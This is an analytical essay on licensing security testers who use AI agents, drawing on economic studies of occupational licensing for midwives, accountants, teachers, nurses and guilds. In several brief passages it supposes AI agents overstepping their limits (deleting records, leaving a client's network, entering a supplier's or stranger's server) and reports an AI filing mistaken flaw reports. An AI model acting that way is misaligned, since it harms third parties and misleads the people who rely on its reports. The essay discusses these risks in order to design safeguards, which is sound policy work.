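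A collection of such records would attract criminals and, if Ball is right about governments' incentives, intelligence agencies. But a scheme that relies on tracing misuse needs the records. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit the use of permissive models under "zero data retention", where it keeps no record of a customer's requests.

The law could reduce the risk by limiting what AI companies keep. Hurel recommends applying long-established principles of information security to government access, such as collecting as little data as possible and setting time limits. The same principles would suit usage records. An AI company might have to delete them after 90 days unless an automatic alert had flagged them, log each time its staff read them, and show them to the government only under a court order. Firms like Crowdfense might still prefer to work locally. For an ordinary penetration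 test, where the client already trusts the tester with its systems, the remaining risk would often be acceptable. A licence would not avoid this risk if it also relied on AI companies to report misuse.

### Verifiers paid by the companies they check

If AI companies choose and pay their verifiers, a strict verifier may lose business to a lenient one. This problem was serious in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which independent inspectors repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory met the legal limit. Some audits were sold for less than the cost of taking the readings.

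Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half of 473 factories to a new auditing system. They chose each factory's auditor at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and had inspectors recheck a fifth of the readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. False reports of compliance fell by 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using better auditors. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed.

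The result is encouraging for Ball's general idea but not for California's version of it. SB 813 lets an AI company pay its own verifier at market rates, provided the payment does not depend on what the verifier finds. A verifier would still know that it might lose next year's contract if it wrote a harsh report. The law also requires the state to create procedures for suspending verifiers with conflicts of interest, but Gujarat had similar safeguards before the experiment. Its auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports.

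A legislature could copy the Gujarat reforms by charging AI companies a levy, assigning verifiers at random and rechecking a fifth of the access decisions the verifiers had reviewed. Rechecking works best when there is a right answer, as when a second inspector measures the smoke from the same chimney. Two reviewers might honestly disagree about how much an applicant would contribute to security, but they are much less likely to disagree about whether she showed a valid passport and her client's written consent.

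## Does licensing improve the quality of work?

An AI company can check a tester's passport and a client's consent without knowing whether the tester is skilled. An occupational licence has to measure skill too, and the theories of Akerlof, Leland and Shapiro don't settle whether it would measure skill well enough to help clients. Economists studying other occupations have found that stricter rules for accountants, teachers and nurse practitioners brought no clear improvement, but that the first licences for American midwives probably saved many mothers' lives.

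### Two problems of measurement

Places that license an occupation differ in other ways from places that do not. Suppose security tests find 8 of 10 serious flaws in a state that licenses testers and 6 of 10 in a state that does not. Licensing might explain the gap, but the licensed state might also have more banks, which pay for longer tests. Researchers can reduce this problem by following both states over time, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If tests in the licensed state already found 7 of 10 flaws before the law, and the other state's figure never changed, the law probably helped testers find one more flaw in 10, not two. The method can still mislead if the licensed state was already improving or passed another useful law in the same year.

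Licensing can also improve the quality of each test without making the public more secure, because some customers stop buying tests. Suppose 100 dental practices each have 10 serious flaws, and an unlicensed tester finds an average of six per practice. A licensing law raises the average to eight, but it also raises the price, and 30 practices stop buying tests. The total number of flaws found falls from 600 to 560, so the practices as a group are less secure even though each test is better. If only 25 practices had stopped, the total would have stayed at 600.

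Anderson, Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, credit the economists Carroll and Gaston with several explanations of how licensing could make health care worse. Patients may treat themselves, doctors may spend less time with each patient, and doctors may settle where they like to live instead of where patients need them. Self-treatment has equivalents outside medicine, such as a householder who rewires his kitchen because he cannot afford a licensed electrician. A study of electricians' work would miss his mistakes, but a count of all electrical accidents would include any accidents they caused. However, if areas with few electricians had more accidents, the reason might be old houses or poverty rather than licensing.

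The two kinds of quality can diverge in child care. Anderson and colleagues cite research by Hotz and Xiao, who found that stricter state rules were associated with better care in child-care centres but also with fewer centres. Children who kept their places probably benefited, but the quality of the remaining centres does not measure the care received by children who went elsewhere.

Studies of military recruits can include people who go without a service, because some recruits seldom saw a dentist before they enlisted. Kleiner and Kudrle found that Air Force recruits from states with the strictest rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than recruits from other states. Carroll and Gaston had earlier found little sign of a benefit among naval recruits, but their study compared different states at one time, so differences in diet or income could have hidden a real improvement.

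### Midwives and the deaths of mothers

At the start of the twentieth century, most American women gave birth at home with the help of a doctor or midwife. About 700 mothers died for every 100,000 live births. Puerperal fever, an infection of the reproductive tract, caused nearly half of these deaths. Many midwives had no formal training, and most states let anyone practise. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen cities and towns began to require midwives to hold a licence.

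Anderson and colleagues compared the change in maternal deaths in states that began licensing midwives with the change elsewhere over the same years. They had figures from before and after the law for 18 states. They estimate that licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%. Midwives attended about 40% of births before the First World War. If the law did not change how many women used a midwife, a 7% fall among all mothers would mean a fall of about 18% among midwives' patients.

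The researchers checked several other explanations. Maternal deaths had not already begun to fall faster in states that were about to pass a law. If doctors and the public had simply learned more about hygiene, deaths from tetanus and from infections unrelated to childbirth should have fallen too, but they did not. Deaths from kidney disease and unknown causes also did not rise, as they might have if midwives and doctors had hidden maternal deaths by recording them under those causes.

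This is strong evidence about the quality of care women received, because the figures cover all mothers in a state. They would include a woman who died in the care of an untrained neighbour because she could not afford a licensed midwife, so the estimate includes any harm done by higher prices.

The requirements for midwives were often modest. Mississippi judged applicants on their character, cleanliness and intelligence, without an exam. South Carolina mainly taught them "what not to do" and simple rules of cleanliness. Eight of the 18 states granted a licence after basic instruction from a public health nurse or county health officer, and even these laws reduced maternal deaths by about 5%. States that relied on an exam did about as well. Those that required graduation from a school of midwifery may have done better, but the difference could have been due to chance.

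Enforcement probably mattered as well. The estimated fall was about 9% in towns and cities, where officials applied the laws more strictly, and less than 4% in the countryside, where the fall could have been due to chance. The evidence on babies is weaker, because infant deaths fell by about 2.6% in the state figures but showed no clear change in the city figures.

Licensing did not make doctors safe. Most states licensed them by 1900, and doctors led the campaign to license or abolish midwives. Yet studies from the period found higher death rates among mothers attended by doctors than among those attended by trained midwives. Doctors may have taken more of the difficult cases, but they also carried infections from their other patients and used forceps too often, though they were licensed to use them. Several states forbade even licensed midwives to use forceps.

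Licensing doctors may still have done some good. Anderson and colleagues report that Law and Kim found stricter licensing of doctors was associated with fewer deaths from appendicitis. Law and Kim used figures from only three years (1910, 1920 and 1930), so their study is much weaker evidence than the midwifery study.

Kiser's study of American births from 1989 to 2021 gives a different result for modern midwifery. Home births rose by 20% to 30% when states licensed midwives who were not nurses, but she found little evidence of any change in the health of mothers or babies. These licences gave women more choice of midwife, and the increase in home births was most noticeable among women with low-risk pregnancies. Her result is therefore weak evidence of what happens when a state excludes untrained midwives from an unregulated trade.

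### Home repairs bought online

*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2024) studied a website where Americans hire people for home improvements. The data covered more than a million requests from 2015, in hundreds of job categories, according to JLC's *Research*. The researchers compared states and occupations that had stricter licensing with those that had looser licensing. Customers in the stricter markets paid more, but they gave no better reviews and were no more likely to use the website again.

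Reviews are a good measure of punctuality and politeness but a poor measure of hidden danger, because a customer who sees that a new light works can't tell whether its wiring will overheat in five years. The study's results are therefore compatible with the view that licensing prevents fires. The ratings also come only from people who hired somebody, so they leave out householders who gave up because of the price. Security testers' clients also have difficulty seeing hidden dangers in the work they buy.

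Farronato and colleagues also found that customers' choices depended more on a professional's reviews than on whether the website had verified a licence, though customers may have trusted the reviews too much. In Akerlof's theory, a licence helps good professionals charge more for better work. A licence that clients ignore will not do this, so it can improve quality only by keeping bad professionals out or making them train.

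### Nurse practitioners and doctors

Nurse practitioners are nurses with advanced training who can do some of a doctor's work. American states differ on how much these nurses may do alone, particularly whether they may prescribe drugs without a doctor's involvement. Security testing may face a similar dispute over whether a junior tester could run an AI agent alone or would need a senior colleague's approval.

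*Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner et al., 2016) compared prices and outcomes under different state licensing rules. Tighter rules made a child's routine check-up more expensive, but the study found no evidence that they made care safer or better. The outcomes it examined included infant mortality and health professionals' malpractice insurance premiums.

Infant deaths and insurance premiums would reveal a serious decline in safety but could miss a small one. Few babies die, and most of those deaths have nothing to do with who carried out a check-up. Insurers may take years to raise premiums after mistakes become more common. The study is more useful as evidence about adding restrictions on top of a licence. Nurse practitioners were already licensed, and states appear to have gained very little by having doctors restrict them further.

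Looser licensing rules might even improve the care families receive. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* used three rounds of a national survey to compare states before and after they let nurse practitioners work independently. Parents rated their children's health more highly after the change, perhaps because it was easier to get an appointment. However, parents' ratings are less reliable than medical tests.

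### A fifth year of college for accountants

A certified public accountant (CPA) may audit the accounts of American public companies. Candidates used to need 120 semester hours of college study, which usually took four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours in 1983, and every other state eventually did the same. The accountants' professional body claimed the extra year would improve CPAs' work. Because states made the change at different times, Barrios (2021) could compare them to study the requirement's effects in *Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality*.

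The rule deterred strong candidates as well as weak ones. At a typical university, the number who passed all four parts of the CPA exam in one sitting fell by about 10%. The number who failed all four fell by about 14%, but the difference between the two falls could have been due to chance. Losing the people who failed all four parts did not improve the quality of accountants, because they would not have received a licence anyway.

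Barrios then collected the online career histories of 17,592 CPAs in 11 states. He compared those who had needed the extra year of study with those who had not, matching them by sex and the year they started work. Those who had needed it did not get promoted faster, become partners sooner or stay longer with their employers. They also left public accounting at about the same rate as the others, and the job descriptions in their profiles showed no sign of better writing, although supporters of the rule had predicted more commitment to public accounting and better communication skills.

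Promotion is an indirect measure of audit quality, because a firm may promote an accountant who brings in clients ahead of one who catches a fraud. Barrios found that people with master's degrees were promoted faster, so his measure could detect some differences between accountants. He accepts, however, that the rule may have had benefits that do not show up in careers. Everyone in the sample also had to pass the national exam, so the study tested the effect of one more year of education and cannot show what would happen if anybody could audit a public company.

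The content of the extra year may explain the disappointing result. Most states did not require the additional courses to be in accounting or business, so candidates could take a second major or unrelated classes. In Oklahoma, a bill that required graduate courses failed after four-year universities lobbied against it, and legislators later passed a version that accepted other higher-level courses. The same could happen to a licence for security testers if it required a degree and colleges helped decide which degrees counted. A tester might then spend a year on general business courses without learning how to stop an AI agent that had left the client's network.

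### Tests for teachers

An exam can keep poor candidates out of an occupation, but it can also deter good ones from applying and misjudge some who take it. Suppose 80 good people and 20 poor ones want to become security testers. A perfect exam would exclude the 20 poor candidates. But if preparing for it takes three months, 10 of the best candidates might take jobs as software engineers instead. A real exam would also be imperfect, so it might fail another 10 good candidates and pass five poor ones. The profession would end up with 60 good testers and five poor ones. A larger share of testers would be good, but clients would have 20 fewer good testers to hire.

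Angrist and Guryan (2007), in *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, distinguish the information, discouragement and ineligibility effects of testing. Discouragement, where a test deters people from applying, does the most harm when the most able people have the best alternatives. Angrist and Guryan cite a study of immigrant doctors in Israel, which suggested that those who obtained a licence and practised had less earning potential than those who did not. Experienced security testers also have other well-paid options. But if able candidates need much less time to prepare, a demanding exam might mainly discourage weaker ones.

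By 1999, 41 US states required new teachers to pass a standardised test. Angrist and Guryan compared teachers before and after states introduced tests, using surveys each covering nearly 5,000 school districts. They measured quality mainly by how selective a teacher's college was, based on its new students' average score on the SAT, a common entrance exam. They found no evidence that testing attracted teachers from more selective colleges, though it raised teachers' pay slightly.

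The average SAT score at a teacher's college was too crude a measure to rule out a useful improvement in teacher quality. In 1997, about 87% of applicants passed the main teaching test. Those who passed had scored 224 points higher on their own SATs than those who failed, but their colleges' averages were only 46 points higher. Excluding the 13% who failed would therefore raise the average teacher's own score by about 29 points, but the college average by only about six. Angrist and Guryan estimated a gain of 1.4 points in the college average for teachers with up to three years' experience, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so their study could have missed a six-point gain from a test that worked as intended.

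The average could also stay the same if testing removed the worst applicants and discouraged some of the best. Parents might welcome that result if a very bad teacher did more harm than a very good one did good. The same argument applies to security testers, since a bad one might wipe a client's database.

One small sign of improvement came from states that tested teachers' knowledge of their subject. The share of inexperienced teachers there who had studied that subject at college rose by 2.7 percentage points, from a low base. The estimate for first-year teachers was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. Tests of basic skills had no clear effect on this share. These results fit the idea that exams work better when they cover the job itself, but the evidence is too weak to prove it.

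Angrist and Guryan did not examine pupils' results, so we also cannot tell from their study whether pupils learned more. A physicist from a famous university might be a poor teacher. The main teaching test might also miss good teachers because it strongly favoured applicants who had attended schools of education, even though they were academically weaker. A security exam written by one training company might similarly favour people who had taken that company's course.

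### What the midwives' licence had that the others lacked

Four conditions probably help explain the different results. The table gives a rough judgment of each case.

| Rule | Low starting skill | Severe harm from bad work | Buyers cannot judge quality | Requirement tied to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First licences for midwives | Often | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Stricter licences for home repairs | Varies | In some trades, such as electrical work | Partly | Varies |
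| Limits on nurse practitioners | No | Sometimes | Partly | Partly |
| An extra year for accountants | No, since candidates also had to pass an exam | Sometimes, for investors | Largely | Weakly |
| Tests for new teachers | Seldom, since most applicants passed | Rarely sudden | Partly | More for subject tests than for basic skills |

The midwives' licence meets all four conditions, but a handful of cases is too few to show which ones matter most. Midwifery was also unregulated before the licence, whereas most of the other studies examined small changes to existing rules. Anderson and colleagues point out that these may have very different effects. A midwife might learn to wash her hands in her first few hours of training, while an accountant might learn very little from a fifth year of college. Where security testers need no licence today, a new one would resemble the midwives' law in this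 respect.

### Security testing against the four conditions

Some security testers have years of experience and several certificates, while others run an automated scanner and put their own logo on its report. A licence can improve average quality much more if the second group is large. A government could estimate its size by planting 20 flaws in a realistic network and hiring 50 firms to test it, without telling them about the experiment. An exam would have few poor testers to exclude if nearly every firm found at least 15 flaws, but the case for one would be much stronger if 20 firms found fewer than five.

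Bad testing can do severe harm, but usually less directly than bad midwifery. A midwife with dirty hands could infect a mother within minutes, whereas a flaw that a tester misses does no damage until a criminal finds it, and the client may repair or replace the system first. Careless use of an AI agent is closer to the midwife's mistake, because the agent can delete records or enter a stranger's server during the test. This is a reason for licensing to focus on how testers control their tools.

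Many clients cannot judge the quality of a security test, especially one that finds nothing. This condition for licensing to improve quality is the easiest to satisfy, but it does not apply equally to every client. A large bank can employ its own specialists and compare reports from two firms that tested the same system, while a dental practice can do neither. A licence would help the practice more, as long as it could still afford a test.

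An exam could closely resemble the work by having candidates break into a simulated network, explain what they found and show that they had stayed within the systems the client had approved. Some of the most useful rules, such as checking the written permission, backing up important data and never leaving an agent unwatched, might be as simple as those for midwives, and a two-day course could teach them. The modest midwifery laws that reduced maternal deaths are therefore some evidence for a short practical requirement, but little evidence for requiring testers to have a degree or spend two years at a licensed firm.

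Even a good requirement would need enforcement. An inspector could ask a sample of firms for their agents' activity records and the matching client contracts, as New York City required midwives to open their homes and equipment to inspection.

### When the model does much of the work

The studies measured human skills that changed slowly, but security testing is changing much faster. GPT-6.2 Astra can break into AISI's hardest simulated network on its own, so a candidate might pass an exam on a similar network just by running the model.

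Suppose an exam asks candidates to find 20 planted flaws. Working by hand, a beginner finds four and an expert finds 14. With a strong AI model, the beginner finds 17 and the expert 18. If the exam bans AI, it will separate the two clearly, but it will test a skill that matters little to a client whose tester uses the model. It would exclude a beginner who could do nearly as good a job as the expert, an example of Angrist and Guryan's ineligibility effect. If the exam allows AI, both will pass, and a better tester may fail because she has an older model.

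An exam could instead measure what the person adds. Examiners could give candidates a recording of an agent reporting a flaw that does not exist, overlooking an unusual payment system, and then following a link from the client's server to a supplier's. Candidates would have to reject the false report, investigate the payment system and stop the agent before it reached the supplier. The maintainers of curl needed the first skill to deal with Anthropic's mistaken reports. New York City's student midwives were taught a skill similar to the third, recognising when they needed a doctor.

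Knowledge of a particular model's mistakes would soon go out of date. A tester who passed the licensing exam in January might know that the model often confused two kinds of server, but by June a new version might have fixed that fault and introduced another. A five-year licence would therefore prove little about her current ability. Frequent exams would solve this, but each one would take up working days at a small firm and could discourage good testers from renewing their licences.

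AI may also change how many poor testers there are. It can help someone who used to rely on a simple scanner do much better work, so a licence would improve quality less. But it can also bring in people who have never tested a network and would not notice that an agent was about to damage one. The experiment with 50 firms could measure both effects if the government let half of them use a strong model and recorded the flaws each firm found and the damage it did. If beginners with AI found as many flaws as experts but crashed more systems, the exam should test whether candidates can control an agent and could leave out writing exploits by hand.

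## What licensing does to entry, prices and earnings

Licensing changes the price and number of security tests as well as their quality. Most studies of other occupations find that licensed workers earn between 5% and 20% more than they would without a licensing law. Licensing also usually reduces the number of people who do the work, but economists disagree about how much.

### A licence in a simple market

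In a hypothetical market, 100 firms each carry out 10 penetration tests a year at $10,000 a test. When the price rises by 1%, clients buy about 1% fewer tests (a demand elasticity of minus 1) and firms offer 1% more (a supply elasticity of 1). A licensing law then excludes 20 of the firms, which cuts supply at every price by 20%.

If the new price is *p* times the old one, clients want 1,000/*p* tests and the remaining firms offer 800*p*. These are equal when *p*² is 1.25, or *p* is about 1.118. The price rises to about $11,180, and firms carry out about 894 tests instead of 1,000. The number of tests falls by less than 20% because the remaining firms do more tests at the higher price.

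If all tests are equally valuable, each remaining test must protect its client about 12% more to make up for the 106 no longer done. An improvement of about 8% would be enough if clients noticed it and valued it in full, because they would then buy more tests at any given price. But the tests may not be equally valuable. A clinic on a tight budget might be among the first to stop buying them, even though a break-in there could do more harm than one at a wealthy design studio.

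Clients in this market still spend $10 million a year, but with 80 firms instead of 100, so each remaining firm's revenue rises from $100,000 to $125,000. Some of the increase pays for doing 11 tests a year instead of 10, and a new firm, unlike a grandfathered one, also has to recover the cost of qualifying. If the tests are no better, clients lose about $1.1 million a year, nearly all of it through higher prices for the tests they still buy.

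### How economists estimate the effects

Economists can rarely observe the same market with and without a licence, so they compare similar markets. Texas licenses dispensing opticians, who supply prescription glasses, but Louisiana does not. Suppose opticians earn 20% more in Texas than in Louisiana, while people in other occupations earn 5% more. The licence might then explain about 15 percentage points of the opticians' earnings gap.

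Some researchers compare only counties on either side of a state border, where customers and living costs should be similar. However, workers can cross the border to avoid a licence. If each county had 100 opticians and 10 moved from the licensed county to the unlicensed one, the licensed county would have 18% fewer than its neighbour, even though nobody had left the occupation.

When licensing laws change, researchers can compare outcomes over time, as in the studies of midwives and accountants. But Makridis and McLaughlin warn in *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* that licensing reforms are correlated with other political changes.

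### What a licence adds to pay

Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, found that American workers with a licence earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. Government certification, which still lets uncertified people do the work, had a much smaller effect on pay. This suggests that licensed workers earn more partly because the law keeps competitors out. But people who get licences may also be more ambitious or capable in ways a survey doesn't record.

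In a later study, *Analyzing the Labor Market Outcomes of Occupational Licensing*, Gittleman, Klee and Kleiner also found that licensed workers had higher pay and better benefits, but left open whether this was because they had used political influence to restrict supply or because they had earned a valuable reputation.

The newest estimates cover much more of the world. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, combined surveys from 44 countries and found that licensed workers earned 6% to 19% more than comparable unlicensed ones, depending on the method. About 14% of workers hold a licence in Denmark, compared with more than 40% in India and South Africa. Licensing was more common in poorer countries and in those where more people work informally. Strict licences may push people into informal work, or badly governed countries may have more of both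 licensing and informal work.

A licence can also lower the pay of people outside the occupation. A restaurant may be able to pay a waiter less if he would need an expensive licence to become a barber. Reason's *Study Finds Occupational Licensing Laws Depress Wages in Other Industries* reports Dodini's estimate that for every extra dollar workers earn from their own occupation's licence, they lose about $2.23 because other occupations are licensed. If this is right, a licence for security testers might slightly weaken the bargaining position of junior programmers and network administrators, who often have the skills to become testers.

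### Weighing higher prices against better work

Higher pay does not prove that licensing is harmful, because consumers may be getting better work. Kleiner and Soltas tried to measure both the costs and benefits of licensing in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (2022; journal version 2023).

In the model, people choose an occupation, decide how many hours to work, and spend their income on one another's services. A licence forces newcomers to train before they can start earning. Some people choose other work, so wages rise and those who remain work longer hours. As in Akerlof's market for used cars, buyers cannot tell which workers have trained, so a worker who trains voluntarily cannot charge more for it. If everyone has to train, buyers may pay more for the whole occupation's work. They may also pay more if the licence drives out people who were never very committed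 to the job.

Kleiner and Soltas used a government survey of more than 600,000 workers from 2015 to 2018. They calculated the share of workers who held a licence in each occupation in each state, and compared it with the share in the same occupation in other states and in other occupations in the same state. They left out occupations that every state licenses, such as medicine and law. Their main results are estimates of what happens when an occupation goes from having no licensed workers to having only licensed ones.

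| Outcome | Estimated effect of licensing |
|---|---|
| Hourly wage | 15% higher |
| Weekly hours per worker | 3% longer |
| Number of workers | 29% lower |
| Entry into the occupation | About 1.1 years later |
| Total gain to workers and consumers from the occupation | 12% lower |

The first three figures are changes in logarithms, which the paper treats as percentages. With an exact conversion, wages are about 17% higher and the number of workers is about 25% lower.

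The number of workers reveals whether the higher wage makes up for the cost of training. If it did, at least as many people as before would choose the occupation. Similarly, total spending reveals whether consumers think that better work makes up for the higher price. If they did, they would not cut their spending and buy other things. The model turns these two changes into a loss:

Change in total gain = (change in number of workers ÷ 3) + (0.6 × change in total spending)

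The 3 represents how readily workers switch occupations when pay changes. The 0.6 depends on how readily they work longer hours and how readily consumers switch to other services. The welfare calculation implies that the number of workers falls by about 24%, slightly less than the main estimate. Dividing that by 3 gives a loss to workers of about 8%. Adding the changes in wages, hours and number of workers gives a fall in spending of about 6%, which implies a loss to consumers of about 3.5%. The total loss is roughly 12%, of which workers bear about 70% and consumers 30%.

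Kleiner and Soltas estimate that consumers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offset about 80% of the price increase, leaving an effective increase of about 3%. That remaining loss to consumers could have been due to chance. The loss to workers was more certain, with higher wages making up for only about 60% of the cost of the required training.

Grandfathering explains much of why practitioners support licensing laws that make the average worker worse off, as Kleiner and Soltas point out. An existing tester who was exempt from the training would get the higher wage without paying for the training, while later entrants would have to pay for it. A licence can therefore benefit incumbents even if the occupation as a whole loses over several decades.

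The 12% estimate depends on figures for how readily workers and consumers switch, which Kleiner and Soltas took from earlier research. Other plausible values give a total loss of between 8% and 22%. Their wage estimate hardly changed when they tried different comparisons, but their employment estimate was less stable. When they compared each occupation only with related ones in the same state, the estimated fall in the number of workers shrank from 29% to 8% and could have been due to chance. The evidence that licensing raises pay is therefore stronger than the evidence that it greatly reduces employment.

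### How many people stay out

The best support for a large fall in the number of workers comes from a study of state borders, Blair and Chung (2018), *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* It counted an occupation as licensed in a state if at least half of its workers there reported having a licence. Measured relative to schoolteaching, occupations had about 17% fewer workers where they were licensed when the study compared whole states, and 27% fewer when it compared counties along state borders. The published version, Blair and Chung (2019), gives the same range.

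The border comparison controls better for local conditions, but it covers only 17 places, and their workers were more likely to be Black, Hispanic or college-educated than American workers in general. It may also count some people who moved to the unlicensed side, so the true effect could be closer to 17%. In the comparison of whole states, licences that took more than a month to earn had about twice the usual effect. This suggests that a two-day course for security testers would deter far fewer people than a long apprenticeship, but the border comparison did not confirm the difference.

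Nursing is an exception. States began to license registered and practical nurses at different times, and *The Labor-Market Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws in Nursing* (Law and Marks, 2017) found that licensing raised nurses' wages by 5% to 10% without reducing the total number of nurses. Patients and hospitals may have wanted more nursing once they trusted nurses' training. Similarly, if a licence led clients in the invented market for penetration tests to value each test 25% more, they would still buy 1,000 tests a year, but at $12,500 each.

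### Who stays out

Licensing deters some workers more than others. Kleiner and Soltas estimate that it reduces the number of workers aged 25 or younger by 48%, partly because it delays their start. They also grouped workers by how often people with similar personal characteristics change occupation. Employment in the licensed occupation fell by 51% in the group that changes most often, but did not fall in the half that changes least often. Someone who might stay in a job for only three years has less reason to spend a year qualifying for it.

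Fees and examinations exclude others. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Occupational Licensing*, which argues for replacing many licences with voluntary certificates, lists both as usual requirements, along with proof of "good moral character". A $1,500 fee would be minor for a tester earning $120,000 a year but would take three months' income from a freelancer abroad earning $500 a month.

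Examinations can also measure something other than skill. *Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws on Minorities* (Law and Marks, 2007 draft) describes a study which found that English-only tests reduced the number of Vietnamese manicurists. It also cites research from Illinois and Missouri in the early 1970s, in which Black applicants for cosmetology licences were 30% less likely to pass than white applicants with the same education and training. An English essay in a security exam could similarly exclude a tester whose clients would be happy with reports in Portuguese.

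Licensing restrictions on people with criminal records are widespread. Blair and Chung studied them using an American Bar Association database of 16,343 such restrictions. Many have little to do with the job, but a hacking conviction is plainly relevant to a job that involves breaking into computers. A harder case is a 35-year-old who was convicted at 19 and has since reported dozens of security flaws to the companies affected. A permanent ban would exclude her, while a board that judged each case could admit her but would have more room to favour people it knew.

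### When a licence opens a door

Licensing may help people whom employers or customers would otherwise distrust. In *Job Market Signaling Through Occupational Licensing* (Blair and Chung, 2025), licences raised Black men's pay most in occupations that barred people with felony convictions. The effect was especially strong at small businesses and in states that restrict when employers may ask about criminal records. Employers who could not check a man's record may have wrongly assumed that he had a felony conviction, which the licence disproved. This benefit depends on excluding people who do have felony convictions.

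In *Effects of Occupational Licensing Laws on Minorities*, Law and Marks (2009) studied the first American licensing laws in 11 occupations, using differences in when states passed them to estimate their effects. They concluded that licensing seldom harmed women and Black workers and often helped them, particularly where customers found it hard to judge a worker's quality. An earlier draft of the paper reports that the share of women rose among engineers, pharmacists and plumbers, while the share of Black workers fell among barbers. Customers may need a licence to be confident in an unfamiliar pharmacist, but they can judge a haircut for themselves.

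Law and Marks also repeated the analysis for people under 35, to check whether grandfathering had hidden harm to women and Black workers. They still found no sign that licensing reduced either group's share of the occupations tested, which excluded midwifery because there were too few young midwives. But they also found little evidence that these early laws had kept many people out. A law that hardly restricts entry can't exclude many minority workers, so the result is less reassuring about a demanding modern licence.

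Klein, Powell and Vorotnikov (2012), in *Was Occupational Licensing Good for Minorities?*, objected that the census recorded people's occupations but not whether they held a licence, so a Black plumber in a state with a licensing law might have been working illegally. Law and Marks (2012), in *Occupational Licensing and Minorities*, replied that such errors, if random, would tend to hide an effect rather than create one. They conceded that licensing might have raised prices and drawn unlicensed minority workers into an illicit market, but thought this less likely because it would not explain why Black teachers gained and Black barbers did not.

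They also added two occupations they had overlooked, insurance sales and estate agency. Licensing had no clear effect on who sold insurance, but it increased the shares of women and Black workers among estate agents. The result for Black workers is fragile because the data included only 108 Black estate agents.

A security tester in Lagos or a self-taught woman without a famous former employer might also benefit from an impartial exam. Voluntary certification could give either of them the same proof of skill without barring others from the work. A licence would add something mainly if clients ignored certificates, or if the licence included a background check they trusted more.

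### From barbers to security testers

Most of these estimates come from local services that people perform by hand. But security testers can work for clients on another continent and hand part of the job to an AI agent. Changing the invented market slightly shows how these differences might matter.

| Assumption | Price of a test | Tests a year |
|---|---|---|
| No licence | $10,000 | 1,000 |
| Licence, as in the first example | $11,180 | 894 |
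| Licence, and clients switch easily (demand elasticity of minus 3) | $10,574 | 846 |
| Licence, and firms expand easily (supply elasticity of 3) | $10,574 | 946 |

If a country licensed only its own testers, clients there could hire unlicensed testers abroad. Prices would then rise less than they do when barbers are licensed, but domestic testers would lose more work. If the law instead applied to the companies that supply the AI models, testers everywhere might need a licence to use those models, and clients would have fewer ways to avoid the higher price.

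Requiring a separate licence in each jurisdiction can also limit where people work. Blair and Chung cite Johnson and Kleiner's finding that state-specific licences reduced moves between states by 36%, while national licences had no such effect. A tester with clients in 12 countries could face 12 sets of exams and fees unless governments recognised one another's licences. Barbers seldom have this problem, so estimates from their trade could understate the burden on testers.

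AI makes it easier for licensed firms to expand, because agents can run more tests without the firm training more employees, and this would reduce the price rise. But a law that kept out newcomers selling cheap, AI-run tests could remove far more than 20% of the supply. Automation might also hide the cost of licensing. Suppose the price of a test would fall from $10,000 to $4,000 without a licensing law, but only to $6,000 with one. A study that compared only prices before and after the law would show a $4,000 saving, even though clients were paying $2,000 too much if licensing had not improved the tests.

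The work changes rapidly, which would probably deter more people from qualifying. A tester's training could lose much of its value when the next model comes out, while a barber may use the same training for 30 years. Testers can also find well-paid work in software engineering. Kleiner and Soltas' results for people who often change occupation suggest that both factors would make entry fall further, unless the required training were short.

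A licence's effect on clients' willingness to pay is harder to predict. Kleiner and Soltas found that licensing tended to increase it more in occupations that more states license. They extrapolated to an increase of about 50% in occupations that every state licenses and none in occupations that no state does. The second estimate suggests that a new licence would not increase willingness to pay, but it may not apply to AI-enabled security testing. Legislatures may have left barista work unlicensed because customers can judge the coffee themselves, whereas AI-enabled security testing is too new for most legislatures to have considered licensing it.

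Security testing may differ most from the occupations Kleiner and Soltas studied in the harm it can do to outsiders, which the 12% loss does not include. They calculate that licensing would break even if each year of required training gave outsiders a benefit worth about 8.6% of the price of the work. They consider this implausible for the occupations they studied, but it is easier to imagine in security testing. For a $10,000 test, the break-even benefit would be $860. If a year of training prevented one accident in every 1,000 tests, and each would have cost other people $1 million, the benefit would average $1,000 a test.

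A missed security test, unlike a missed haircut, can also harm outsiders, because a company with unrepaired flaws may leak its customers' data. In the first example, fewer accidents in the 894 remaining tests would save outsiders $894,000 a year. But if each of the 106 lost tests would have saved outsiders $10,000 by preventing break-ins, outsiders would lose $1.06 million, more than they gained.

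## What guilds and licensing boards did with control over entry

How much a licence raises prices depends partly on how many people it keeps out. For several centuries, master craftsmen in most European towns used guilds to decide how many people to keep out of their own trades. In the United States today, practitioners hold a majority of the seats on most licensing boards. A board for AI-enabled security work would probably include working testers too, because few other people could judge the work.

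### How a craft guild worked

A craft guild was an association of the masters of one trade, such as weaving or shoemaking, usually in a single town. By law, no one else could practise the trade there. Guilds had spread across much of Europe by the thirteenth century (Ogilvie 2014, *The Economics of Guilds*), and in some countries they lasted until the 1860s or later.

A boy who wanted to become a master usually began as an apprentice, working for several years with little or no pay. Many guilds then required him to spend some years as a journeyman, or day labourer. Journeymen often had to travel from town to town, and the guild usually capped their wages. Finally, he might have to pass an examination or make a "masterpiece", a sample of his work for the guild to judge.

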